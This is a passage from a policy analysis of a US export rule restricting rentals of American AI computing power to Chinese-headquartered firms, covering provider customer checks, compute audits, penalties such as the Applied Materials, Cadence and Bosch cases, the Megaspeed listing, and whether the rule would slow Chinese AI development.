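The provider would report any customer that matched the government's high-risk profile to the Commerce Department, but could still serve that customer unless another rule, such as the Entity List rule, forbade it. The provider would keep records of whom it had served and refused, and would continue to watch for a sudden increase in use or signs that a customer was doing something other than what it had described.

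### What a provider can see

The last of these checks depends on how much a provider can observe. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines this in detail and compares providers to airlines, which have to keep passenger records, verify identities and sometimes refuse boarding.

Providers already hold billing records and basic technical data on how their hardware is used. They can calculate from these how much computing a customer has consumed. Heim and colleagues think providers could also develop ways to tell what kind of work a customer is doing, for example whether it is training a large model or answering users' questions. Egan and Heim had suggested looking at the size of the cluster and how the chips are connected, which the customer usually specifies in its order. They thought network traffic might be another clue, since training requires chips to exchange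 data constantly.

A provider can't tell what data a model is learning from, or whether the developer has run a particular safety test, unless it can read the customer's code and data, which most contracts forbid. Some providers also sell "confidential computing", which encrypts a customer's work even while the chips are processing it, so the provider can't read it. Heim and colleagues think the same technology might also help with oversight. With more research, it might let a customer prove a specific fact about its program, such as the type of data it used, without showing the program to anybody.

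Technical changes since then have mostly made the provider's job harder. Developers now put much more of their computing into reinforcement learning, in which a model produces huge numbers of answers and a scoring system rewards the good ones. The chips spend most of their time generating text, which can look much like serving a model to the public. Some training methods also need less communication between chips, which makes network traffic a less reliable sign of training. Nvidia has also extended confidential computing from single chips to linked groups of them, which makes it more practical for large models.

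Still, this matters less for section 744.24 than it would for a rule about training. A provider has to know who the customer is and how much capacity it has, and the provider's own records show the capacity. It needs to know the type of work only when the customer relies on the exemption for recommender systems. In that case, the provider might ask the customer to describe the work in writing and run it on a dedicated cluster, then check that its usage is at least consistent with that description.

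### The 2024 proposal on foreign customers

President Trump's 2021 order on malicious cyber activity was meant to make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers, so that hackers could not rent servers under false names. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added a requirement to report foreign customers who trained very capable models. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out both orders.

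Every American provider of rented computing infrastructure would have needed a written customer identification programme. The provider would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, email, telephone number, internet addresses, and means and source of payment, and verify the identities of the customer and its beneficial owners. It would also have been responsible for foreign companies that resold its services. If a reseller failed to run proper checks and did not correct this, the provider would have had to end the relationship within 30 days.

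Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule as of early December 2026. Trump's revocation of the Biden order in January 2025 removed the main basis for the reports on AI training, but Trump's own 2021 order could still support the identity checks. Egan and Heim had suggested using that order to require light checks on all customers and full checks on those above their threshold.

As a result, an operator in Osaka now has a stronger reason under export law to investigate a Chinese customer than an operator in Virginia does. The Virginia operator must still avoid customers under Treasury sanctions, but the 2024 proposal would have created its first general duty to identify its foreign customers.

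### "Robust due diligence"

The November 2026 rule comes closest to requiring data centres abroad to investigate their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects chip exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence" on customers, including anyone in a D:5 country or Macau who owns or controls them. The bureau doesn't explain in its introduction to the rule how far back these companies must trace ownership, which documents are sufficient or how often they should check again.

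The wording also leaves open whether poor checks are a violation in themselves. BIS describes due diligence as "part of complying with this new control", and the control is a licence requirement. An operator that does no checks probably hasn't broken section 744.24 if it has no Chinese customers. But if it has a large Chinese customer, BIS will point to the missing checks as evidence of wilful avoidance. The expectation of due diligence is likely to matter most then, because the operator can no longer easily argue that it had no reason to ask.

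The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has been more specific with chip factories. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) responded to companies that had asked for clearer procedures. Factories already have to presume that certain chips are controlled, and BIS could write a similar presumption for rented computing. A provider would treat any customer above the threshold as covered until it obtained specified documents on the customer's owners, so it would gain nothing by avoiding questions. This presumption would be hard on honest customers in countries with poor company records, so BIS would need to accept a fairly wide range of documents.

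Until BIS does something like this, operators have to decide for themselves how much checking is suitable. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes the expected approach as "risk-based", and presents compliance as what data centres give in exchange for access to controlled chips. A name check and an annual confirmation may be enough for a Japanese car maker that has been a customer for ten years, but a two-year-old holding company that wants 3,000 chips needs closer checking.

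### A reseller in Jakarta

Resellers are probably the hardest customers to check. Suppose a company in Jakarta rents 2,000 H100s from the Osaka data centre for a year and sells the capacity to its own customers. The operator will never meet those customers. Its only contract and account are with the Jakarta company, which pays about $35 million at two dollars per chip-hour.

When it signs the contract in March 2027, the operator knows that the Jakarta company is a reseller and that 2,000 H100s amount to nearly 32 million TPP, well over twice the threshold. It doesn't know where any of the chips will end up. Reselling is an ordinary business, so these facts alone don't yet give the operator knowledge of a restricted use. But restricted use is an obvious possibility and the rule expressly covers indirect access, so the operator would take a considerable risk by asking no questions.

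An operator that sells to a reseller should first find out who owns the reseller and what its record in the business is. Then it needs the names, headquarters and ultimate parents of the reseller's large customers, and the total capacity going to companies from D:5 countries and Macau. The total matters because many small customers may together exceed the threshold, depending on how BIS counts. If some of those customers are also resellers, the operator needs the same information about their customers. The contract should require the reseller to give notice before any of this changes, and should let the operator suspend service while it investigates. Without the right to suspend service, the operator may have to choose between breaking its contract and violating the EAR.

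The reseller may refuse to name its customers out of a legitimate worry that the operator could approach them directly and offer a lower price. An independent auditor could check the list and tell the operator only whether any customer is covered and how much capacity such customers have. If the reseller also refuses the audit, the operator should treat that as a warning sign.

Suppose a reseller tells the operator that it has no Chinese customers, and its paperwork looks sound. Then a monthly payment arrives from a Hong Kong company that the contract doesn't mention. The operator has to ask about it. The reseller replies that the company is an affiliate that handles its finances, and it sends supporting records. The operator can reasonably continue, though it ought to check again who owns the reseller.

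In June a support engineer in Osaka gets a question from an email address at a Shanghai AI developer about a failed training run on 1,200 of the chips. The developer might be advising an Indonesian company, but given the payment from Hong Kong, that is no longer the most likely explanation. The operator can see from its own records that the run was a single job using chips with a total of about 19 million TPP. Unless the reseller can quickly provide a convincing alternative explanation, the operator is aware of a high probability that it is providing a covered company with computing power above the threshold.

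The operator then has to stop the service, or bring it below the threshold, until it has a licence. Reducing the service is awkward because the reseller decides which of its customers use which chips. Asking the reseller to remove the developer would mean trusting a company that has apparently just lied. The operator could limit the whole account to 750 chips, which would put it under the threshold whoever used them, but the reseller's honest customers would lose capacity too.

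If knowledge is required for changes of use, the operator probably committed no violation before June, because it had asked sensible questions and received plausible answers. Its position would be much worse if the engineer had solved the problem, closed the request and told nobody. BIS could argue that the company had the information from that day, and its guidance expects firms to ensure that staff pass such information on. Providers therefore need to train support and billing staff as well as lawyers, because they are most likely to notice a change of use.

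The Jakarta company knew about the developer from the beginning. It also decided who used the chips, so it may be a "party making the transfer" that needed a licence itself. The company that sold the servers to Osaka knew the least. If the operator orders more in July, the seller will depend on what the operator tells it, so sellers are likely to ask data centres for written statements about their customers.

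### Privacy, cost and customers who leave

Customer checks can put private information at risk even when they work as intended. Directors would have to give home addresses and identity numbers to a cloud company, which might lose them in a data breach. Developers worry more about their code and training data. Egan and Heim recall the 2016 dispute in which Apple resisted the FBI's demand for help unlocking a phone, and expect a similar fight if officials ask providers to look inside customers' work. They propose using only information that providers already need for billing and contracts, or can get by asking. This largely addresses the developers' concern about code. It protects directors less, but a provider could verify an identity document without keeping a copy.

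Some of the warning signs Egan and Heim suggest could lead to unfair treatment. A provider that looks for "ties" to China may start to distrust any company with Chinese-born managers. They ask about current affiliations, which is a better test than origin. BIS could help by saying that nationality alone is not a warning sign.

Banks' experience suggests that compliance can become very expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. They expected computing providers to spend far less, because the threshold they proposed would affect only a few customers of a few large providers, whose sales teams already check that such customers can pay. The threshold in section 744.24 is much lower, covering customers who spend roughly $13 million a year at data centres anywhere in the world. Operators also have to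 investigate large customers of every nationality to find out which ones have Chinese parent companies.

Small operators have fewer lawyers to do this work. The smallest are largely spared, because a data centre with 500 H100s in total and no linked sites can't exceed the threshold, whoever its customers are. The work is harder for an operator with a few thousand chips and no compliance department. Powers (2026) observes in *Mind the Gap*, an analysis for the think tank CSIS, that the Commerce Department is emphasising enforcement while engaging less with industry. That hurts companies that can't afford outside advice and need someone to tell them what "robust" means.

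BIS could help by creating a safe harbour. It would publish a list of checks and promise not to infer knowledge from a provider's failure to do more, as long as the provider had no evidence that the customer's answers were false. Dishonest customers would study the list and prepare for it, as they do with banks, but they would have to forge documents and keep their stories consistent for years. Small providers would at least know when they had done enough.

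The remaining objection is that customers who dislike the questions will go elsewhere. Egan and Heim say that oversight of this kind depends on other governments adopting it too, as do Heim and colleagues. This dependence was a serious weakness of the 2024 proposal, which would have applied only to American providers and their resellers. Section 744.24 is less exposed to the problem because its requirement applies wherever the American chips are. A customer who moves from a data centre in Osaka to one in Dubai should face the same questions if the chips there are American and the Dubai operator believes BIS might find out if it didn't ask them.

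## How breaches could be found and punished

Smuggling a server leaves evidence that outsiders can find, such as a customs declaration, a freight company's tracking records, and an empty rack in the data centre that supposedly received it. Renting out computing power in breach of section 744.24 leaves none of this evidence, because the chips stay where the exporter said they would go. A data centre in Osaka looks the same whether its tenant is a Japanese hospital group or an AI developer in Shanghai.

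Nearly all the evidence of a breach is in the provider's records, such as the contract, the invoices and the log of which machines were assigned to which account. The provider may be the company that broke the rule, and it often keeps those records in a country where American investigators can't demand them. BIS will therefore usually depend on a tip, a confession or a licence condition that requires the provider to share its records.

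### Finding chips and finding customers

Avellar and Grunewald describe ten checks that they think BIS, exporters or private auditors could start using within about a year. They wrote before the November rule and focused mainly on chips that go missing. The third column of the table gives their ratings, based on judgement rather than tests, of how reliably each check would detect a violation. The last column covers how much each check would help against a hidden rental.

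| Check | What it can establish | Rating | Help with a hidden rental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing shipping documents | Whether chips followed the declared route | Low | Little |
| On-site inspection | Whether the chips are in the building | High | Little, unless inspectors also see customer records |
| Inspection by video (two versions) | The same, at lower cost | Medium | Little |
| Recalling randomly chosen chips | Whether those chips are still in the country | High | None |
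| Timing a chip's replies | Roughly where a running chip is | High | None |
| Closer customer checks, and audits of them | Who the customer is | Medium | Some |
| Comparing stated use with the customer's business | Whether the order makes sense | Low | Some |
| Auditing compute per customer | How much each customer received | Medium | Most |

The checks with the best ratings help least, because they show where a chip is, not who is using it. For example, a trusted server could send a message to a chip and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost less than $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Nvidia is developing a version of this check. But a chip in Osaka would pass it even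 if a Shanghai developer were using the chip.

Inspectors can be deceived even when they visit in person. A 2026 indictment accuses three men connected with the server maker Super Micro of showing inspectors non-working copies of servers that had already gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the equipment runs. Rented equipment does run, so inspectors have to ask who is using it.

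### Auditing the compute each customer receives

The compute provisioning audit, as Avellar and Grunewald call it, comes closest to answering this. The provider links its allocation logs and billing records for the period to each customer's account number, and adds measurements of utilisation or power draw if it has them. It then uses the cumulative-use formula to calculate each customer's total operations, assuming a standard utilisation if it has no measurement, and compares the sum of all the customer's jobs with the chip-hours billed. Twice a year, it sends the totals and supporting records to BIS or to an accredited auditor.

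Despite the name, the provider does most of this work itself, and the auditor checks it. There are no accredited auditors yet because BIS has no accreditation scheme. BIS does have some experience of relying on private verifiers, since its January 2026 policy on chips for China requires a qualified outside laboratory to test every shipment before it leaves the United States. But a laboratory can test a chip directly, while an auditor of rented compute has to decide whether to believe a company's records. If the provider also chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient.

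Avellar and Grunewald consider the audits fairly intrusive and suggest limiting them to customers who use more than a set number of chip-hours per quarter in places with a high risk of prohibited uses. For section 744.24, the data centre's location is a poor guide, because a Chinese developer's account in Osaka matters as much as one in Johor.

The audits would also need to report the most chips each customer had at any one time. They add up operations, but section 744.24 limits capacity, so a company that rented twice the permitted capacity for one week would look like a minor customer in a half-yearly report. The provider's logs already show this peak number of chips, so BIS could ask for it.

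### What the audits would miss

A customer that spreads its work over several providers would look small in each provider's report. Avellar and Grunewald propose a system for providers to share information, modelled on the one American banks use to spot fraud. They also warn that some of the most worrying uses, including weapons development, may not need an exceptional amount of computing. An audit limited to large customers would not cover these smaller uses.

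Most of their checks rely partly on trusting the exporter or the chips' owner, who could falsify the records. An auditor can make this harder by comparing the records with figures from other sources. Suppose export filings show that the Osaka data centre has received 10,000 H100s. Over six months, those chips could supply 43.8 million chip-hours. If the customer records add up to 30 million, the operator has to explain the other 13.8 million, and its electricity bills should show whether chips were really idle for that time.

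But if a provider records a real job under a false customer name, all these totals will agree. The audit also doesn't verify the names on the accounts, so it would have revealed nothing wrong with the Jakarta reseller until someone asked who was behind it. Compute audits therefore have to be combined with customer checks, and a provider determined to lie can defeat both for a while. Former employees and competitors may then be BIS's best sources, and they can report through its telephone hotline or online form.

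### The bureau's resources

BIS would have to read these reports and follow up on the suspicious ones. Avellar and Grunewald say the bureau's small budget and outdated technology already make it hard to enforce the current rules. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the bureau for fiscal year 2027, more than double the $191 million Congress provided for 2024, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt this would be enough.

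BIS also has few export control officers at embassies abroad, and some cover several countries. They already have to check machine tools, aircraft parts and electronics, and auditing a cloud company's allocation logs takes different skills from inspecting physical goods.

This is why Avellar and Grunewald give so much of the work to private companies. They also want BIS to build an online platform that would compare reports with licences and shipping data and pass the mismatches to staff. For rented compute, at least, that seems a better use of new money than hiring many more inspectors, because three people who can read billing data could probably examine more rentals in a month than thirty inspectors visiting server halls.

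### Fines, prison and denial orders

The maximum civil fine for each violation is twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum, which Compute Law Blog gives as $374,474, whichever is greater. Wilful violations carry criminal penalties, which under the Export Control Reform Act can reach $1 million per violation and, for individuals, 20 years in prison.

Wilfulness will be hard to prove for many rentals that began before November 2026, because a provider can produce a 2009 letter from BIS that put such services outside the regulations. That defence is much weaker for a contract signed after the new rule.

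BIS can also issue an order denying a company's export privileges. The company then may not take part in exports subject to the EAR, and others may not supply it with such items or service the ones it has. If BIS believes a violation is imminent, it can issue a temporary order for up to 180 days without warning the company, and can renew it. Unlike the Entity List, denial orders can apply to American companies. Such an order would ruin a large American cloud company and hurt thousands of uninvolved customers, so BIS would be very reluctant to use one.

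BIS can act against a foreign provider by issuing a denial order or adding it to the Entity List. In March 2025, it added two Chinese firms for selling products to parties already on the list, including Huawei and its chip-design affiliate HiSilicon. It could list a data-centre operator on similar grounds without proving a violation, which makes a listing much quicker than a fine.

### Twice the value of what?

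Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-making equipment, paid the maximum fine in February 2026. BIS had put one of its Chinese customers on the Entity List in 2020. In 2021 and 2022, the company sent that customer ion implanters, machines that alter the electrical properties of silicon, by way of its Korean subsidiary, which assembled them. It had no licence. BIS valued the shipments at about $126 million, so the ceiling was

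2 × $126 million = $252 million,

and the company agreed to pay all of it. It also had to commission several audits of its compliance programme and certify the results to BIS every year. A provider could easily end up in the same position, with a customer that was unlisted when the contract began.

The value of the transaction is on the invoice when machines are sold, but it is less obvious when they are rented. Suppose the Shanghai developer rents 1,000 H100s in Osaka without a licence, at $2 per chip-hour on a three-year contract, and BIS finds out after six months. The chips are worth, say, $25,000 each.

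| What counts as the transaction | Value | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Rent for the six months | $8.8 million | $17.5 million |
| The chips | $25 million | $50 million |
| Rent for the whole contract | $52.6 million | $105 million |

If the server maker knew about the developer, its own violation is the sale, so the price of the servers is the natural basis for a fine. The fine could cover the entire shipment even if the developer used only part of it.

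The operator's case is harder. If it already had the chips, its violation is an in-country transfer through a change of use, with no sale price. Under BIS's penalty guidelines, the transaction value for a lease of US-origin items is generally the value of the lease. That suggests using the rent, although the guidelines don't specify whether a long lease counts in full when BIS stops it early. BIS could object that compute rental isn't a lease of the chips, since the customer never has them, but it would then be harder for BIS to explain why the rental is a transfer at all.

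The rent for the unlicensed period seems the fairest basis for the fine. It grows as the breach continues, so a provider that stops early faces a smaller fine. It doesn't work when the customer pays no rent, for example when a Chinese-owned data centre gives its parent company free use of the chips. When there is no usable price, the guidelines allow BIS to use market value or the economic benefit to the violator, and the fixed maximum is always available. BIS could specify which measure to use in the final version of the November rule.

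Whether a fine of this size deters anyone depends on the chance of detection. If a provider makes a profit of 30 cents on each dollar of rent, and the fine is twice the rent, breaking the rule is profitable on average as long as BIS catches fewer than 15 percent of such rentals, which may well be the case. For an operator that needs new chips every year, losing its supply is probably a larger threat than the fine.

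### What Cadence and Bosch knew

Cadence, which makes chip-design tools, sold to a listed Chinese university that was using another name. BIS's case depended on what the company had "reason to know" from the staff and campus that the named customer shared with the university. In its settlement with BIS, Cadence admitted 56 violations over five years. Employees of its Chinese subsidiary had known who the customer was, and the American parent paid the fine. A computing provider with a sales office in Shanghai faces the same risk, because what employees there know can count against the whole company.

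Cadence eventually froze the account because of the link with the university. It then agreed to assign the contracts to Phytium, a processor designer with overlapping staff, and to transfer goods and technology it had already supplied. That led to two more violations, even though BIS did not list Phytium until April 2021, after the transfers, probably because the EAR separately prohibits knowingly dealing in illegally exported items. A provider that suspends a suspicious customer and then lets a sister company take over the reservation would risk the same accusation.

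This prohibition could also affect people who had nothing to do with the original rental. If a supplier sent chips to Osaka without the required licence, anyone who learns of this may break the rules by buying, financing, repairing or using them. For some operators that would be worse than a fine, since they could own a hall full of chips that nobody may lawfully use or repair.

Bosch misjudged the direct product rule, but it was still liable because it knew who its customers were. It reported itself and paid much less relative to its sales than the other two.

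| Company | Value of the goods | BIS penalty | Penalty as a share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | $126 million | $252 million | 200% |
| Cadence | $45.3 million, plus the later transfers | $95 million | About 210%, leaving out the transfers |
| Bosch | $72.4 million | $36.2 million | 50% |

Bosch's penalty is almost exactly half the value of its sales and a quarter of the maximum. BIS's guidelines also cap the starting penalty at half the value of the sales when a company discloses a violation that isn't egregious. BIS suspended another $3.6 million or so because Bosch was giving up a similar amount of profit to the Justice Department.

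Disclosure explains only part of the difference between the Cadence and Bosch cases. Cadence's technology went to developers of supercomputers for China's military and nuclear weapons programmes, while Bosch's sensors are common in phones and cars. Still, a provider that discovers a hidden Chinese parent behind a large account has good reason to stop the service and quickly report what it found. It has less reason to report if it thinks nobody else will see its records, which is another argument for audits.

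### What is known about Megaspeed

Much less is certain about Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company that BIS listed in November 2026. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement that month that the investigation began after Commerce's own monitoring detected suspicious activity. In June 2025, BIS agents and Singaporean officers carried out an in-person end-use check at the company and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

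Commerce paused its inquiry at the Justice Department's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). This may help explain why 17 months passed between the check and the listing. Nvidia had stopped selling to the company in the month of the check, long before the government listed it.

The claim that Megaspeed diverted chips to China remains unproven. BIS based the listing on a risk of diversion, and Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) found no report of criminal charges against the company as of 24 November. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips.

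The census could do much to settle the claim that chips were moved to China. It can't settle the suspicion that Megaspeed sold Chinese companies remote access, because anyone could have been using a chip that was in its proper rack. Only the customer records could show such sales, which might have been legal at the time.

Prosecutors have had more success in cases where hardware was physically moved. The joint statement lists 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, all over alleged chip smuggling. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. Prosecutors can show a jury how many servers were involved, but a case about rented compute would rest on account logs and on what a sales manager understood about who owned the customer.

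### Providers with no business in the United States

American export law binds a foreign company that resells or transfers American chips because "the law follows the goods", a government phrase that Avellar and Grunewald quote. BIS can impose a civil fine on such a company without any other government's help, but collecting it can be difficult. Bosch had a reason to pay because it had a large American business to protect, but a data-centre operator in Johor with no American bank account can leave the fine unpaid. BIS's practical response is then to cut off the operator's supply.

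Criminal cases depend even more on other countries. The Justice Department can indict a foreign executive, but another country must usually arrest and extradite the executive before a trial can take place. Extradition treaties usually require the conduct to be a crime in both countries, and few countries make it a crime to rent computing power to a Chinese company. An indictment can still make travel risky. In 2018, Canadian police arrested Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at Vancouver's airport at the request of the United States, which had accused her of fraud.

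Singapore's handling of Megaspeed shows how far a friendly government may go in helping the US. According to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026), Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore's investigation was about whether the company had broken Singapore's own laws. The authorities had questioned Alice Huang and released her because they found no basis for prosecution. Wong also said he didn't want companies to use Singapore to get around American controls. So Singapore will help American agents enter a building and will act against false declarations, but it hasn't promised to punish breaches of US rules as such.

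The same limits apply to evidence. An operator abroad can refuse BIS's request for its customer records. BIS has more influence where it has issued a licence, because it can make access to records a condition, as it did for the approved data centres of 2024. Locally owned data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and the other three countries now need licences for their chips, so BIS can require audits there too. A Japanese operator that says it has no large Chinese customers doesn't need a licence, so it hasn't agreed to any such conditions. The rule is therefore hardest to enforce against an operator that hides the customers for whom it needed a licence.

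Local law may also stop a willing operator from cooperating. Under European data protection law, a demand from a foreign agency isn't normally enough to justify handing over personal data, such as the names and home addresses of a customer's directors. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign law enforcement without the government's approval. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, passed the same year, lets companies sue those who carry out discriminatory foreign measures against them. An Osaka operator with a subsidiary in Shanghai could therefore be fined by the US for keeping the developer as a customer, or sued in China for dropping it.

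Some of these conflicts are avoidable. An operator can get its customers' consent to disclosure when they sign, which is much easier than asking once an investigation has begun. An auditor in the operator's own country could examine the records there and tell BIS only how much TPP goes to covered companies. BIS needs names only if the total is above the threshold. In that case the operator needs a licence, and BIS can refuse to consider the application until it learns who the customers are.

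## Would cutting off rented computing power achieve its aim?

Enforcing section 744.24 will take money and foreign cooperation, so the benefits need to be substantial. The aim could be to slow the use of AI by China's armed forces and intelligence services, or to slow China's AI industry as a whole. American officials and lawmakers have cited both aims, and each requires a different rule.

Heim and Egan wanted to keep American computing power out of military modernisation, domestic surveillance and intelligence operations without weakening American technology companies. A limit on companies on the Entity List suits this aim, because officials can list the institutes and contractors that do this work. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, has a broader aim. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he said the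 November rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race". A Chinese developer can threaten that lead without doing any military work, so a test based on where a company is headquartered suits his aim better.

The Bureau of Industry and Security emphasises national security and says it wants the world to adopt American technology for "legitimate commercial purposes". But its rule requires a licence even for a Chinese bank's large computing cluster, which fits the broader aim. Kurland (2026) also considers the rule's implications for industry and competition with China in *New Export Controls on Remote Access*, an analysis for the think tank CSIS.

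Even the narrower aim arguably requires a headquarters test. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so a listed weapons laboratory can download a model that an unlisted company trained in Malaysia. Limiting the laboratory's own rentals would therefore achieve little. However, the laboratory can also download open models from other countries, so slowing Chinese developers deprives it only of whatever advantage the best Chinese model has over those. That advantage is probably real at the moment, but it is much smaller than the value of the model itself.

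### How much Chinese companies rent abroad

The case for cutting off rentals depends on three claims: that Chinese developers rely on chips abroad, that they can't soon replace them, and that losing them would slow the work the United States is worried about.

No public figure covers all the rentals, but reporters have found some large ones. The table shows two from Noah Tan's *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) and one from w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026). The last two columns are rough calculations that treat every chip as a GB200 running at 40 percent of its peak 16-bit speed.

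| Customer | Provider or location | Chips | Multiple of the BIS threshold | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up | Indonesian data centre | About 2,300 Blackwells | 8 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Tencent | Japanese cloud provider | 15,000 B200s | 50 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud, in Malaysia | 36,000 B200s (planned) | 120 | 2.8 × 10²⁶ |

Noah Tan doubts that individual rentals are large enough to matter much, and says INF Tech has orders of magnitude fewer chips than it would need to train a new frontier model. Tan is roughly right about INF Tech, which would need about seven years to match Epoch AI's estimate of the computation used to train Grok 4. But ByteDance's cluster could match it in a little over five months.

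The three rentals together equal about 135,000 H100s. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total from demand at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and a companion article reached nearly the same number from supply. The three rentals would be about 5 percent of that. But there are probably much larger rentals. The research firm SemiAnalysis believes that ByteDance is Oracle's largest customer, and their biggest shared cluster, in Southeast Asia, may grow to the equivalent of 250,000 Nvidia B300s. That would equal more than 600,000 H100s at 8-bit precision and bring the known rentals to about a quarter of ChinaTalk's estimate.

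*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent, which puts a ceiling on how much Chinese companies could be renting. They must be using far less than that, because American developers rent so much of it, but the gap between their known rentals and the ceiling is very large.

It is clearer that some developers depend on foreign chips for training. In *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* ("The risk to Chinese companies of using Southeast Asian computing power is rising", 2026), the Chinese magazine Caijing describes a common compromise as "train abroad, run at home". Developers do the demanding training work overseas and answer users' questions on weaker chips in China. Caijing also reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training its Kimi K3 model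 on GB300 chips in Thailand. The magazine considers K3 close to the best American models, and in some respects ahead of them.

Chinese companies' behaviour also suggests that they need these chips. Four days before BIS released its rule, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that the companies were trying to rent more capacity abroad because they feared new restrictions. They would have had little reason to hurry if they could easily have used domestic chips.

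### Could they replace it?

Huawei makes China's leading AI chips. Under the plans it announced in September 2025, its Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 8,000. The older 910C, which combines two processors, has a TPP of about 12,000, and Nvidia's GB200 has 40,000. Huawei expects the Ascend 970 to reach 32,000 at the end of 2028, still below the GB200, which Nvidia's customers were already using in 2025.

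Huawei can partly make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, and China has plenty of electricity to run them. But China has trouble making enough chips, mainly because it is short of high-bandwidth memory. Domestic memory production should grow considerably in 2027 and 2028, so the shortage may last a year or two.

Imports could fill the gap sooner. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* reports that in January 2026 China approved imports of more than 400,000 H200s for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Those chips would have about three times the computing power of the three rentals in the table. But few or none may have arrived. According to The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026), Chinese customs refused to admit H200s, Beijing then told companies to favour local hardware, and American officials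 knew of no sales by March. The rental rule's effect on Chinese developers therefore depends partly on how many foreign chips their own government lets them buy.

Restricted companies might also get computing power from smuggled chips. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The difference is somewhat more than the reported value of ByteDance's planned cluster, so smuggling on this scale could replace one large rental but probably not all of them.

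Companies that can no longer rent computing power abroad may find it easiest to rent in the United States, where section 744.24 probably doesn't apply. Gardizy reported in *China's Nvidia Loophole* that ByteDance had rented Nvidia's best chips there from Oracle and that state-owned China Telecom had sought a similar deal with other providers. Noah Tan thinks Chinese companies usually prefer other countries because Washington can collect intelligence more easily at home. Some may accept that risk once Johor and Osaka are closed to them. This is a serious weakness in the rule if the aim is to slow China's whole industry.

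### How much would it slow them down?

Chinese developers have repeatedly said that they need more computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. In its technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world partly to using less computing power in training. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power and left little for research. Developers may exaggerate the shortage because it is a convenient explanation for being behind, but DeepSeek identified a specific effect on its model.

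Epoch AI's eight-month halving estimate gives a very rough idea of the delay, because a developer with less computing power can wait for better methods to make up the difference:

delay = 8 months × log₂(1 ÷ share of computing power left)

A country that lost a quarter of its computing power would fall behind by 8 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.75), or about 3.3 months. A company that trained almost entirely abroad and lost three quarters of its computing power would fall behind by 16 months. The true delay could be longer, because researchers need computing power to find better methods. It could be shorter if the company buys new chips or moves existing ones from serving users to training.

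A three-month delay could matter in commercial competition, where developers release new models several times a year. It matters less for military purposes, because armed forces often take years to adopt new software. Noah Tan points out that some military uses, such as autonomous weapons, need chips nearby, although rented chips are good enough for training models or analysing intelligence. He writes that at least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations have sought restricted technology through foreign clouds. This shows state interest, but not how much of the work was military.

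The rule also does little to stop Chinese models from spreading. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Bresnick (2026) argues that American chips and cloud services give those models a platform. If an Indonesian company downloads an open Chinese model and runs it for Indonesian customers on rented American chips, no covered company is using the computing power. Cutting off the developer may delay its next model, but people abroad can keep using the current one.

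### CSET's objections three years later

CSET advised against restricting rentals partly because the gap between the chips available in China and those elsewhere was small. That was reasonable when Nvidia had only recently stopped selling China slightly weakened versions of its best chips. The gap has since widened, so by CSET's reasoning the case for restriction is much stronger now. If large numbers of H200s reach China, the gap will narrow again, though Nvidia's Blackwell chips will still be well ahead.

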